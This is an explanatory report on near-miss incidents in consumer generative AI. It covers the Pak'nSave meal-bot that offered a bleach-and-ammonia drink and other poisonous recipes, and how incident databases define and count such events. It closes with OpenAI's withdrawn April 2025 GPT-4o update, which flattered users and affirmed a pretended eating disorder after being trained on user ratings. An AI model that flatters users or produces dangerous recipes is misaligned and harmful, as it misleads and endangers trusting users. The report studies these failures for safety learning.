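# Learning from near-miss incidents in consumer generative AI

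## What counts as a near-miss in consumer generative AI

A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or that caused much less harm than it could have. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have collected reports of such events for decades. Consumer generative AI means products that generate text, speech or images for the general public, such as chatbots, companion apps, talking toys and recipe planners. These products sometimes produce dangerous output, but often nobody gets hurt because a filter blocks it or the user recognizes the danger. Learning from these cases first requires deciding which of them count as near-misses.

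Near-misses are worth studying partly because serious accidents are rare, so an organisation that waits for them has little to study. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and cited a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety events caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cited a medical estimate that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has established the ratio for chatbots, and Wei and Heim only suggest that near-misses would be similarly valuable if AI resembles healthcare in this respect.

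Unlike an accident, a near-miss can show which safeguard held as well as which ones failed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in deployed AI, treats near-misses as data on the health of a whole deployment rather than as stray user anecdotes. The evidence that collecting them prevents accidents comes from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI.

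### One recipe, four terms

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched an online recipe tool. Its launch notice, *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), invited shoppers to enter at least three leftover ingredients and get a recipe back. By August people were posting revolting results on social media. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, saw them and entered ammonia and bleach to see whether the tool had built-in warnings. It returned a recipe for a drink called "aromatic water mix" and advised serving it chilled.

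The Guardian's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (2023) gave the version most people remember, but Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) correctly identified the gas as chloramine. Bleach gives off chloramine vapour when mixed with ammonia and chlorine when mixed with acids. Both can injure the lungs. The bot also gave other users recipes for a bleach mocktail, ant-poison sandwiches and french toast flavoured with turpentine. Neither outlet reported that anyone had made any of these recipes.

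A *flaw* is a weakness in a system, whether or not it has led to an event yet. Here, the flaw was that the tool would make a recipe out of almost anything. Foodstuffs, the parent company, told Newshub that it had included rules against items that are not ingredients, but those rules did not block bleach. The flaw was presumably there from the first day, even when shoppers were entering ordinary ingredients such as potatoes and carrots.

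A *hazard* is a condition or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. The flaw created a hazard when Pak'nSave opened the tool to the public, because many homes contain both chemicals and the tool presented poisonous recipes as cheerfully as safe ones. The same flaw would have endangered nobody on a test machine that only engineers could reach.

A *near-miss* requires an event. Suppose a shopper gives the tool a whole shopping list, including cleaning products, gets the recipe, starts to pour and stops because of the smell. That is a near-miss under all the definitions compared below. Hehir's case is harder to classify because he was testing the tool and was never going to drink the result; he told Newshub that "you'd have to be a real idiot to do it". Still, the live product gave the recipe to a member of the public, nothing in the product stopped it, and a less knowledgeable user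 could have received the same words. It seems right to call it a weak near-miss, though calling it a demonstration of a flaw would also be reasonable.

If a reader had mixed the drink and inhaled the vapour, the same output would have contributed to actual harm and so counted as an *incident*. An event can be both an incident and a near-miss. For example, a minute of coughing beside an open window is harm, and therefore an incident, but it is also a near-miss because the harm was so much less than it could have been.

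### What the developer, the vendor and the user can see

The *developer* of a consumer AI product is the company that trains the underlying model. The *vendor* sells or offers the product, often on top of another company's model. Pak'nSave was the vendor here. It created the tool with the agency FCB, according to FMCG Business' *Savey Meal-bot helps shoppers save money and slash food waste*. In its launch notice, Pak'nSave credited "the magic of AI" and named no developer. Pak'nSave belongs to a large retail business, but many vendors are small, with few staff, no dedicated safety team and usually no control over the model they use.

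When a vendor rents a model over the internet, each request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can in principle see the prompt and the answer and compare similar requests from many products. It cannot see the screen on which the answer appeared or tell whether the reader was a child. If the vendor runs a downloaded copy of the model, the developer sees nothing. The vendor knows its product and its customers and can keep logs, but it does not know how the developer trained the model or what trouble other vendors have had with it. Only the user knows what happened after the answer arrived, and the user cannot tell whether many other people received the same one. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. They add that fuller logging, the obvious remedy, raises privacy concerns.

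Pak'nSave was looking at some of the ingredient data it held. The FMCG Business item listed the most popular ingredients, with potatoes first, and mentioned that people had also entered less obvious ones. The data behind that list would probably have shown the bleach too, if anyone had searched for it.

Complaints do not reach everyone in this chain equally. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. If AI products follow the same pattern, vendors hear most of what users notice, and developers, who alone can retrain the model, hear much less. Public records do not always make up for this. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *AI Meal Planner Suggests Hazardous Chlorine Gas Recipe*, names Pak'nSave as both developer and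 deployer and does not identify the underlying model. Another vendor using the same model could not tell from the entry that the case might concern it.

### Who or what catches a bad output

The model may refuse a dangerous request, as the developer trained it to do. If it doesn't, an automatic filter may block the request or the answer. Staff may spot the problem in a log or a complaint, or the user may recognise that the answer is dangerous. If all of these fail, only luck can prevent harm, for example if the user has no ammonia at home.

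Sidhu and colleagues describe providers that screen live traffic with fast classifiers, pass flagged conversations to slower, more thorough ones, and periodically review pooled logs. Of these layers, only the fast screening can keep a bad answer from the user. The slower checks can help providers learn from a bad answer, but they detect it only after the user has read it.

In the meal-bot case, the model wrote the recipe and the vendor's rules let it pass. Staff could not have stopped it, because no human reviewed the recipes. A notice on the site said so and told users to rely on their own judgement. Users were therefore the last safeguard, and as far as anyone knows, that safeguard worked. A spokesperson told The Guardian that the company was disappointed that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, and annotators at the AI Incident Database also classed the case as misuse.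 Misuse fairly describes what Hehir typed, but it does not explain why the model and the vendor's rules failed before the answer reached him, and a company can fix those two safeguards.

What a near-miss can teach depends heavily on who or what caught it. A refusal indicates that the developer's training covers the request, while a block by the filter indicates that only the filter does. When the user catches the problem, all of the companies' safeguards have failed. This is the most alarming of these three outcomes and the least likely to be recorded, since the user may simply close the window. A near-miss caught by luck leaves almost no trace, so records become sparser as the events become more serious.

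Better automatic monitoring would only partly help. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That study covered faults in running services. The share reported by people may well be higher for harmful answers, because a poisonous recipe written in fluent, friendly prose triggers no technical alarm.

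### The definitions in use

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in November 2020, counts both harm and "near harm" as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets two conditions for near harm. The system must have helped to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system must have interrupted that chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm, because the safeguard is part of the system.

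The database has a separate tier of "issues" for potential harm without a qualifying event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed it in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after reports that did not qualify as incidents had built up in the review queue. One of their examples is the finding that small changes to street signs can fool a machine-learning system. Nobody had yet exploited this weakness, so it was a flaw, in the terms used above, and not an incident.

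*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm and "hazard" for those that could plausibly do so. It expressly places near-misses under hazards. The hazard category is so wide that the OECD's monitor of news reports has applied it to a Finnish government plan to adopt AI across the public sector.

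Wei and Heim use a four-step scale: hazard, situation, near-miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with an outside environment. They call hazards and situations "issues", and near-misses and harm events "incidents".

A fourth definition comes from safety engineering. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for analyzing how failures of control cause accidents. The paper's glossary defines a near-miss as an unplanned and unacceptable event that did not lead to a loss but could have under different conditions or in a different environment.

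| Source | What "incident" covers | Where near-misses belong | Hehir's recipe, on this wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton and McGregor | Harm and near harm | Among incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Probably an issue |
| Perset and Aranda | Actual harm | Among hazards | A hazard |
| Wei and Heim | Harm events and near-misses | Among incidents | A near-miss, or a situation if nobody was at risk |
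| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | Events that result in a loss | In a category of their own | A near-miss |

Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error, which closely matches Hehir's test. Yet the AI Incident Database lists the meal-bot in the first row as Incident 594, with "potential users" as the harmed party. The event dates from 2023 and the current guide from October 2026, so the editors may not have revisited the entry. Annotators find it hard to distinguish near-misses from harm even with the record in front of them. In an early set of 100 annotated cases at the database, they marked 41 as harm, 15 as near-misses and 44 as unclear.

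Comparisons of incident totals have to allow for these differences, because one scheme counts events that another excludes. Most legal definitions begin with harm that has already happened. The engineers' separate category for near-misses seems the most useful for learning. Readers can't learn which safeguard held from a hazard that never led to an event, and if near-misses are grouped with general risks or injuries, readers have to separate them again. The engineers' phrase about different conditions is the weak point of their definition, because almost any wrong answer could hurt some reader under some conditions.

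### The counting problem

At hypothetical rates of one message per user per day and one blocked message in ten thousand, a chatbot with a billion users would block 100,000 messages a day. Investigating each for an hour would occupy 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Wei and Heim warn that a reporting system with too low a threshold is overwhelmed by reports of doubtful use. Counting every blocked message as a near-miss would also produce misleading totals, because a vendor that tightened its filter would record more near-misses as its product became safer, and a vendor with no filter would record none.

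Counting only what users notice and report misses most near-misses. Users don't report a wrong answer they believe, and small children usually don't report problems with a talking toy. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect some kinds of harm, especially diffuse ones, and depend on the people affected to come forward. Publicity also distorts the count. The meal-bot recipes, for example, surfaced in a burst after screenshots began to circulate.

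The rule in the AI Incident Database's guide falls between these extremes. In effect, it counts an output only if it got past the built-in safeguards. This excludes most routine blocks, but it also excludes cases in which the model and the first filter failed and the last filter held, which a safety team would very much want to examine. Someone also still has to find the outputs that got through, which is difficult because nothing stopped them at the time.

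A severity cut-off would keep only events that could have killed or seriously injured someone, like the "serious hazard" in Perset and Aranda's paper. But because the harm did not happen, its size is a guess. The cut-off would also exclude smaller events, though Perset and Aranda allow that an accumulation of lesser incidents may amount to a serious one.

Grouping events by cause reduces the labour without discarding any of them. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" for systems that repeat the same failure many times. Their example was facial recognition at checkpoints, where a separate record for every misidentification would soon overwhelm the editors. Later events with the same system, the same causes and similar harms go under the first record. Under this approach, the bleach mocktail, the ant-poison sandwich and the turpentine toast are variants of one case. The drawback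 is that someone has to judge that two events have the same cause before anyone has investigated either. Unless the editors also keep a tally, they lose track of how often the failure happens, which is often the first sign that a fault is getting worse. Whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many is still an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

None of these cut-offs is satisfactory alone. A large service could reasonably combine them by recording routine blocks only as totals by type, investigating one example of each new failure that got past at least one safeguard, and counting repeats.

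Most vendors do not have a billion users, however. The meal-bot produced about 88,300 unique recipes in just under 22 months before PAK'nSAVE retired it in March 2025, or about 134 a day. Even in the first two months, when Foodstuffs counted 35,000 meal ideas, the rate was around 550 a day. One employee could have skimmed that many ingredient lists each day, and a search for a few dozen household chemicals would have taken seconds. At this volume, a vendor can check all of its product's output if it keeps the logs and assigns someone to do it.

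## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

A vendor can learn from its own near-misses by searching its logs, but other vendors can learn from them only if somebody publishes an account. The two best-known places to look for one are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Volunteers and editors compile the Database by hand, while software fills the Monitor from daily news. Together they hold more than 20,000 entries, but consumer near-misses are hard to find in either.

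### From event to entry in the AI Incident Database

In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation's record of accidents and incidents and on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software weakness a number that everyone can cite. He hoped product builders would consult the database before launching anything. For example, a manager planning a video recommender for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos and would write requirements to prevent a repeat.

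Anyone can submit a report through a web form, but four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the most active submitters are current or former editors of the database. By about May 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors come across an article about an incident and send it in, though a few run keyword alerts. Most submissions are news stories, but some are legal filings, academic papers or social media posts.

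An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident, for which Atherton and McGregor supply a 60-second checklist. The story must concern a specific event, the AI system must pass a "but-for" test (without it, the event would not have happened), and the harm must amount to more than ordinary friction. Near harm can also qualify. Editors must also check that the story is not just a later lawsuit or correction concerning an older event.

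McGregor and colleagues called their definition of an incident "eventy" because it required that something had happened. Contributors kept sending articles about things that had not happened yet, such as an AI "prosecutor" that China was developing or the risks of deepfakes for people who meet online. The editors kept these articles because they thought readers could still act on the warnings, and the resulting backlog led to the separate tier of "issues".

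In most cases the choice between the two tiers depends on whether someone alleges harm or near harm. This rule works against near-misses, because a user who recognised a dangerous answer and closed the window usually has no reason to make an allegation, whereas people who have been hurt and their lawyers do.

Variants, the repeat cases that editors file under an existing incident, need no outside report, so a user could add a bad output that no journalist had noticed. The first case of each kind still needs a public report. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues planned to collect bad generated text as variants, and hoped the examples would grow into safety tests for the whole industry.

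### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The OECD's monitor uses software rather than volunteers to find and classify incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the current procedure, which dates from November 2024. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into one "event". About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, uses a short summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

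The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority classification. If the summary pointed to an incident but two of the three articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using the three articles from the outlets that rank highest in their countries. It also compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge it with one of them. The OECD warns that it does not verify the underlying news reports.

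The OECD monitor collects articles for four days after an event. A story that surfaces later, in a lawsuit or a long magazine piece, is likely to become a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues found that this happens often enough to affect the counts. They also found that the monitor picks up general stories about a pattern of harm rather than a single event.

Under the OECD's definitions a near-miss is a hazard, but the monitor's models do not reliably classify it as one. In November 2025 the toy company FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, after reports that it had explained how to light matches and discussed sexual topics in a consumer watchdog's tests. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) mentions no child who was hurt, but the monitor labelled the case an incident because the bear's answers constituted "direct harm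 to the health and safety of children". A related entry, the OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025), treats the tests themselves as proof of realised harm.

The OECD's *Experts Warn of Risks from AI-Powered Toys for Children* (2026) covers researchers' general worries about similar toys. According to the automatic explanation, the article reports no realised harm. The monitor thus classed a dangerous answer given to a tester as an incident, but not a warning that such answers might occur. The models seem to treat a bad output as harm in itself and to reserve "hazard" for cases with no output to describe. If so, many consumer near-misses would be classed as incidents.

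### Counting the near-misses

Neither collection appears to publish a count of its near-misses, and the available figures are poor substitutes.

The AI Incident Database has grown from fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 to 1,460 in the count by Mengesha and colleagues. Entry numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026, but they don't show how many incidents the database holds. Annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have labelled some of the incidents by type of harm, and their labels include near-misses. The most useful figure is still the 15 near-misses in the early batch of 100 cases. The same share of the whole database would be about 220 near-misses, but this extrapolation is very weak because the annotations are optional and the database has since added a great many deepfake and chatbot cases.

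The newest entries suggest a lower share. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed five incidents in mid-September 2026. In two, police officers had used a licence-plate reader to track women. In the others, a medical transcription tool had added false drug use to a patient's record, a man had allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, and an attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. All five involve actual or alleged harm, and the last two concern generative tools open to the public.

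The OECD counts hazards as well as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in its monitor, so hazards made up 37% of the total. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, reported that 25% of entries in August 2024 were marked "future threat", roughly the same idea under the older procedure. Ledford also found relatively few future threats in consumer products, consumer services and food, the sectors where talking toys and recipe planners would be expected to appear.

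By late November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards. Of the 20 newest, all dated 26 or 27 November, nine are incidents and eleven are hazards, according to the attached explanations. Six of the hazards are warnings or forecasts, including a bank's estimate of future job losses and a speech by the Pope. Two concern military equipment. The other three are a threatening video from Iranian state media, a dispute over chip sales, and a South Korean inquiry into cheating with AI that found no evidence of it. None of the eleven hazards is a near-miss, and only one, an Estonian warning about the data security of DeepSeek, Qwen and another tool, concerns consumer chatbots.

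Twenty entries from two days are a small sample, and even a random sample of that size with no near-misses would be compatible with a true share of up to about one in seven. Still, the sample shows that the total of 5,312 hazards mostly counts things other than near-misses.

There seems to be no overall count of consumer generative AI incidents in either collection. The closest is a search by Mengesha and colleagues for chatbots that encouraged, or did not discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. They found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were general accounts, and three were reports of safety tests in which a chatbot had given a bad answer. Only the three safety tests are likely near-misses.

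The same search of the OECD monitor gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but it held fewer separate cases on this question. For comparison, the paper's rough estimate for 2025 is four million conversations of this kind.

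Other collections do not fill the gap. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is also edited by hand and was somewhat larger than the AI Incident Database in May 2024, with 905 entries. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as an event "that becomes public". This excludes any near-miss that a vendor keeps to itself. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database had only six data fields in common, so combining the two is laborious. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of risk and severity (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) but adds no events of its own.

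People who reuse the data also mix near-misses with actual harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, presents an index of how often AI goes wrong and counts the AI Incident Database as a source of realised harms, although the database also accepts near harm. The paper concedes that its index does not separate the two. An insurer would want to distinguish them, because a vendor whose safeguards stop most failures is a better risk than one whose users get hurt.

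### The meal-bot in both collections

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Pak'nSave meal-bot, *Incident 594*, shows how much detail about a near-miss can be lost by the time it is recorded. The entry has a one-sentence description and cites only The Guardian's article. Its title repeats the newspaper's mistake about the gas, which a second source could have corrected. The variants section is empty, even though other users had obtained several additional poisonous recipes.

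The label for the type of risk, which software assigned, also differs between stored copies of the page. The case is labelled "false or misleading information" in one copy and "lack of capability or robustness" in another at the AI Incident Database. Either label is defensible, but a product manager who filtered the database for one of these risks, as McGregor imagined, would find the meal-bot in one version and miss it in the other.

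More importantly, the entry does not name the model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and that ChatGPT, also running on GPT-3.5, refused to write a recipe with water, bleach and ammonia. This is probably the most instructive fact in the case, because it suggests that OpenAI had a working safeguard against this request that did not carry over into the supermarket's product. The bot's instructions to turn any list into a recipe may have overridden a safeguard in the model, or ChatGPT may have had an extra filter. Any company building on GPT-3.5 in 2023 would have wanted to know which, but the entry does not address the question.

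The entry also omits the prompt, apart from a mention of "non-food household items". It has no account of which safeguards failed, of the user who saw the danger and drank nothing, or of any repair. It is useful to know that a recipe bot once suggested something poisonous, but a reader could not use the entry to rebuild the test that exposed the fault or check whether a later version passed it.

The OECD monitor appears to have no entry for the New Zealand meal-bot. A later entry, *AI Recipe Generators Pose Health Risks with Dangerous Outputs* (OECD, 2024), covers recipe generators in devices from Apple, Samsung and Google. One of the recipes combined bleach and ammonia, so the underlying article may have been retelling the New Zealand case. The summary mentions no injury, but the monitor classified the event as an incident that had "directly led to a significant harm" and listed physical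 injury and death among the harm types. Someone searching the monitor's hazards for near-misses would therefore not find it.

The two collections differ even in how many events they record for the AI toys. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1277* combines FoloToy's bear, a robot from the company Miko and custom chatbots on Character.AI in a single entry. The OECD monitor has at least three entries for AI toys from the same few weeks, the third of which is *AI Toys Expose Children to Harmful Content and Privacy Risks* (2025). Combining products in one entry hides how many failed, while separate entries make one wave of publicity look like a series of events.

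### Which near-misses reach the news

Both collections depend on journalists, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from event to entry as a funnel. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definitions. Losses compound across these six stages, so if half of the events dropped out at each one, fewer than 2% would become entries.

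At almost every stage of being recorded, near-misses are less likely than injuries to get through. Nobody goes to hospital, sues or calls the police, so the institutions that usually alert reporters to harm never learn of them. That leaves entertainment value as the reason to cover them. As an example of the events most likely to be included, Mengesha and colleagues describe an American chatbot that produces a shocking output, goes viral and prompts a company statement. The meal-bot fits this description, except that it was not American. If it had suggested a dangerous canning time for green beans, the recipe might have been a greater threat to shoppers because it would have looked normal, but probably no newspaper would have printed it.

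The consumer near-misses that do enter the public records were also mostly found by people looking for them. Liam Hehir typed in bleach to see what would happen, a consumer watchdog tested the bear by asking it questions, and the self-harm search turned up three safety tests. The records therefore contain near-misses that testers can provoke in an afternoon, but few that develop over months of ordinary use.

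Language and geography narrow the selection further. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the three most common sources in the AI Incident Database when Agarwal and Nene examined it, and Richards and colleagues describe its reports as almost exclusively in English. The OECD monitor draws on a wider range of sources, as its recent entries from Korea, Estonia and Brazil show, but it also uses press reports. On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD calls media reports a starting point, since many incidents are never disclosed.

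Media attention also distorts trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is rising, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. A fall in reports about bad recipes could mean that recipe bots had improved or that editors had lost interest in them. The number of articles in an entry also doesn't indicate how serious the incident was. McGregor had expected it to reflect public interest, but one prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding articles when they ran out of time or when the new articles contained no new information.

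### What the OECD's 2025 framework asks

Direct reports from vendors and users would not depend on press coverage, and the OECD has designed a form for them. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 questions from four existing schemes, including both collections discussed here and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29 questions, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

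The severity options on this form are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster", so a vendor could report a near-miss as a hazard and state what kind of harm it might have caused. However, the question about the amount of harm covers deaths, injuries, losses and the number of people affected, with no version for harm that almost happened. The form also has no question about how close the event came to hurting someone or, most importantly, what stopped it.

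Set against the gaps in the meal-bot's record, the framework would have helped with some of them:

| Detail another vendor would need | Incident 594 | OECD's 2024 recipe entry | The 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Missing | Device makers only | Optional |
| Prompt | "Non-food household items" | Bleach and ammonia, for one recipe | Optional, under steps to reproduce |
| Safeguard that failed or held | Missing | Missing | No question |
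| What the vendor fixed | Missing | Missing | Optional, under actions taken |

There is a reasonable case for so few compulsory questions, since a member of the public cannot know which model a supermarket uses, and a long form would discourage people from reporting. The framework also lets national authorities make more questions mandatory. But a vendor knows the model or can find out. Every submitter already has to state their relation to the event, so the form could require more of vendors than of bystanders. One extra question, on what prevented the harm, would let readers separate near-misses from forecasts and speeches.

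Perset and colleagues intended to test the framework by opening the monitor to submissions from the public. The OECD's methodology page still describes that process as under development. Until submissions open, the 29 questions do not help the monitor collect near-misses that the press has ignored.

### Do vendors act on the entries?

The editors of the AI Incident Database know that their record is incomplete. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that careful examination of past events will still make safer systems possible, even while new technologies keep producing ambiguous cases. McGregor originally argued, in part, that the database would create pressure for safety. An employee who can send a colleague a link to an earlier failure has a better chance of winning an argument about safety, and a company can no longer claim that nobody could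 have known once failures are on a public list.

The claim about research is well supported. Scholars have used collections of publicly reported incidents to classify privacy risks and system failures, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' own disclosures. Richards and colleagues cite a university course in which work with the AI Incident Database increased students' sense of urgency about AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, show that even incomplete records can establish a minimum number of harms. But in their self-harm example, the main estimate relied on figures published by OpenAI, and the databases had little effect on the result.

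The record is much less useful to engineers. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database has fallen short of its original, aviation-inspired aim, because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to prevent a repeat. As an exception, they mention a researcher who identified 24 separate sources of risk from public documents after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, but he had official investigators' reports to work with, and no official body investigates incidents like a bad recipe.

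There is little evidence that the AI Incident Database puts pressure on companies. The database invites companies to respond to entries, and since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found 163 tagged reports attached to 48 of them, but 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others contained remarks that journalists or regulators had extracted from a company. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. In these, the companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. One of the five, Microsoft's apology for its chatbot Tay, dates from 2016, four years before the database opened, so the entry cannot have prompted it.

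Richards and colleagues found no responses from businesses that had deployed another company's language model, the group that matters most here. The tags probably miss some, such as the Pak'nSave spokesperson's answers to The Guardian's questions about the meal-bot. But a quotation in a newspaper gives other vendors little they can use, and even a thorough response can omit the most useful part. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a statement in which Facebook described how it had removed a network of deceptive accounts. The editors noted that the statement contained nothing on preventing a recurrence.

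There seems to be no published case of a vendor changing a consumer AI product because of an entry in either collection. Where companies or agencies did change something, they were responding to pressure from other people, which the databases then documented. FoloToy suspended sales after the testers' findings caused a public outcry, and the OECD's entry recorded the suspension afterwards. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

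The lack of examples cannot show that the entries have no influence, because successful prevention leaves few traces. If McGregor's imaginary product manager read an entry, added a requirement and prevented a failure, nobody outside the company would hear about it. For now, though, claims that the entries influence products are unsupported. Vendors could provide evidence with little effort by citing the entry number whenever an earlier case leads them to change a product, as software companies already cite vulnerability numbers in their security update notes.

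## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and its public post-mortem

In May 2025 OpenAI published an unusually detailed post-mortem of a ChatGPT update that it had withdrawn after a few days, explaining what failed, why, and what the company changed. Because OpenAI develops and sells ChatGPT, it had access to the training process, the logs and the complaints, and could supply technical detail that news reports lack. The episode looked like a near-miss at the time, but people have since sued OpenAI over deaths and injuries that they attribute to the same model.

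### From launch to withdrawal

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected users to find the change subtle and did not explain it in detail.

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, described one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes the chatbot's reply, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".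 As in Liam Hehir's bleach test, both users were testing the product and were in no danger themselves.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

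OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, and it listed some planned fixes. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer post of 2 May, which reminded him of a good post-mortem of a service outage.

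### How users' ratings shifted the model

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

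The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to rate responses that agree with them highly. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply to a bad business plan scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. The flattering reply wins once ratings make up more than 37.5%. If two changes each added ten percentage points to the weight of ratings, either one alone would bring it to 30% and leave the frank reply ahead, but both together would bring it to 40% and put the flattering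 reply ahead.

OpenAI described a similar combined effect. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when assessed alone. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called all this an early assessment. Neither post reports the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the ratings signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

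### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on prepared test questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
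| A/B test, a trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it slightly off |

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied on the same kind of feedback that had probably caused it. If people reward flattery during training, they will reward it in a trial too. A short trial is also more likely to measure how much users enjoy a compliment than how weeks of agreement affect them. The safety evaluations concentrated on users who wanted to cause harm, and so gave less attention to users who trust the model, for whom sycophancy is most dangerous.

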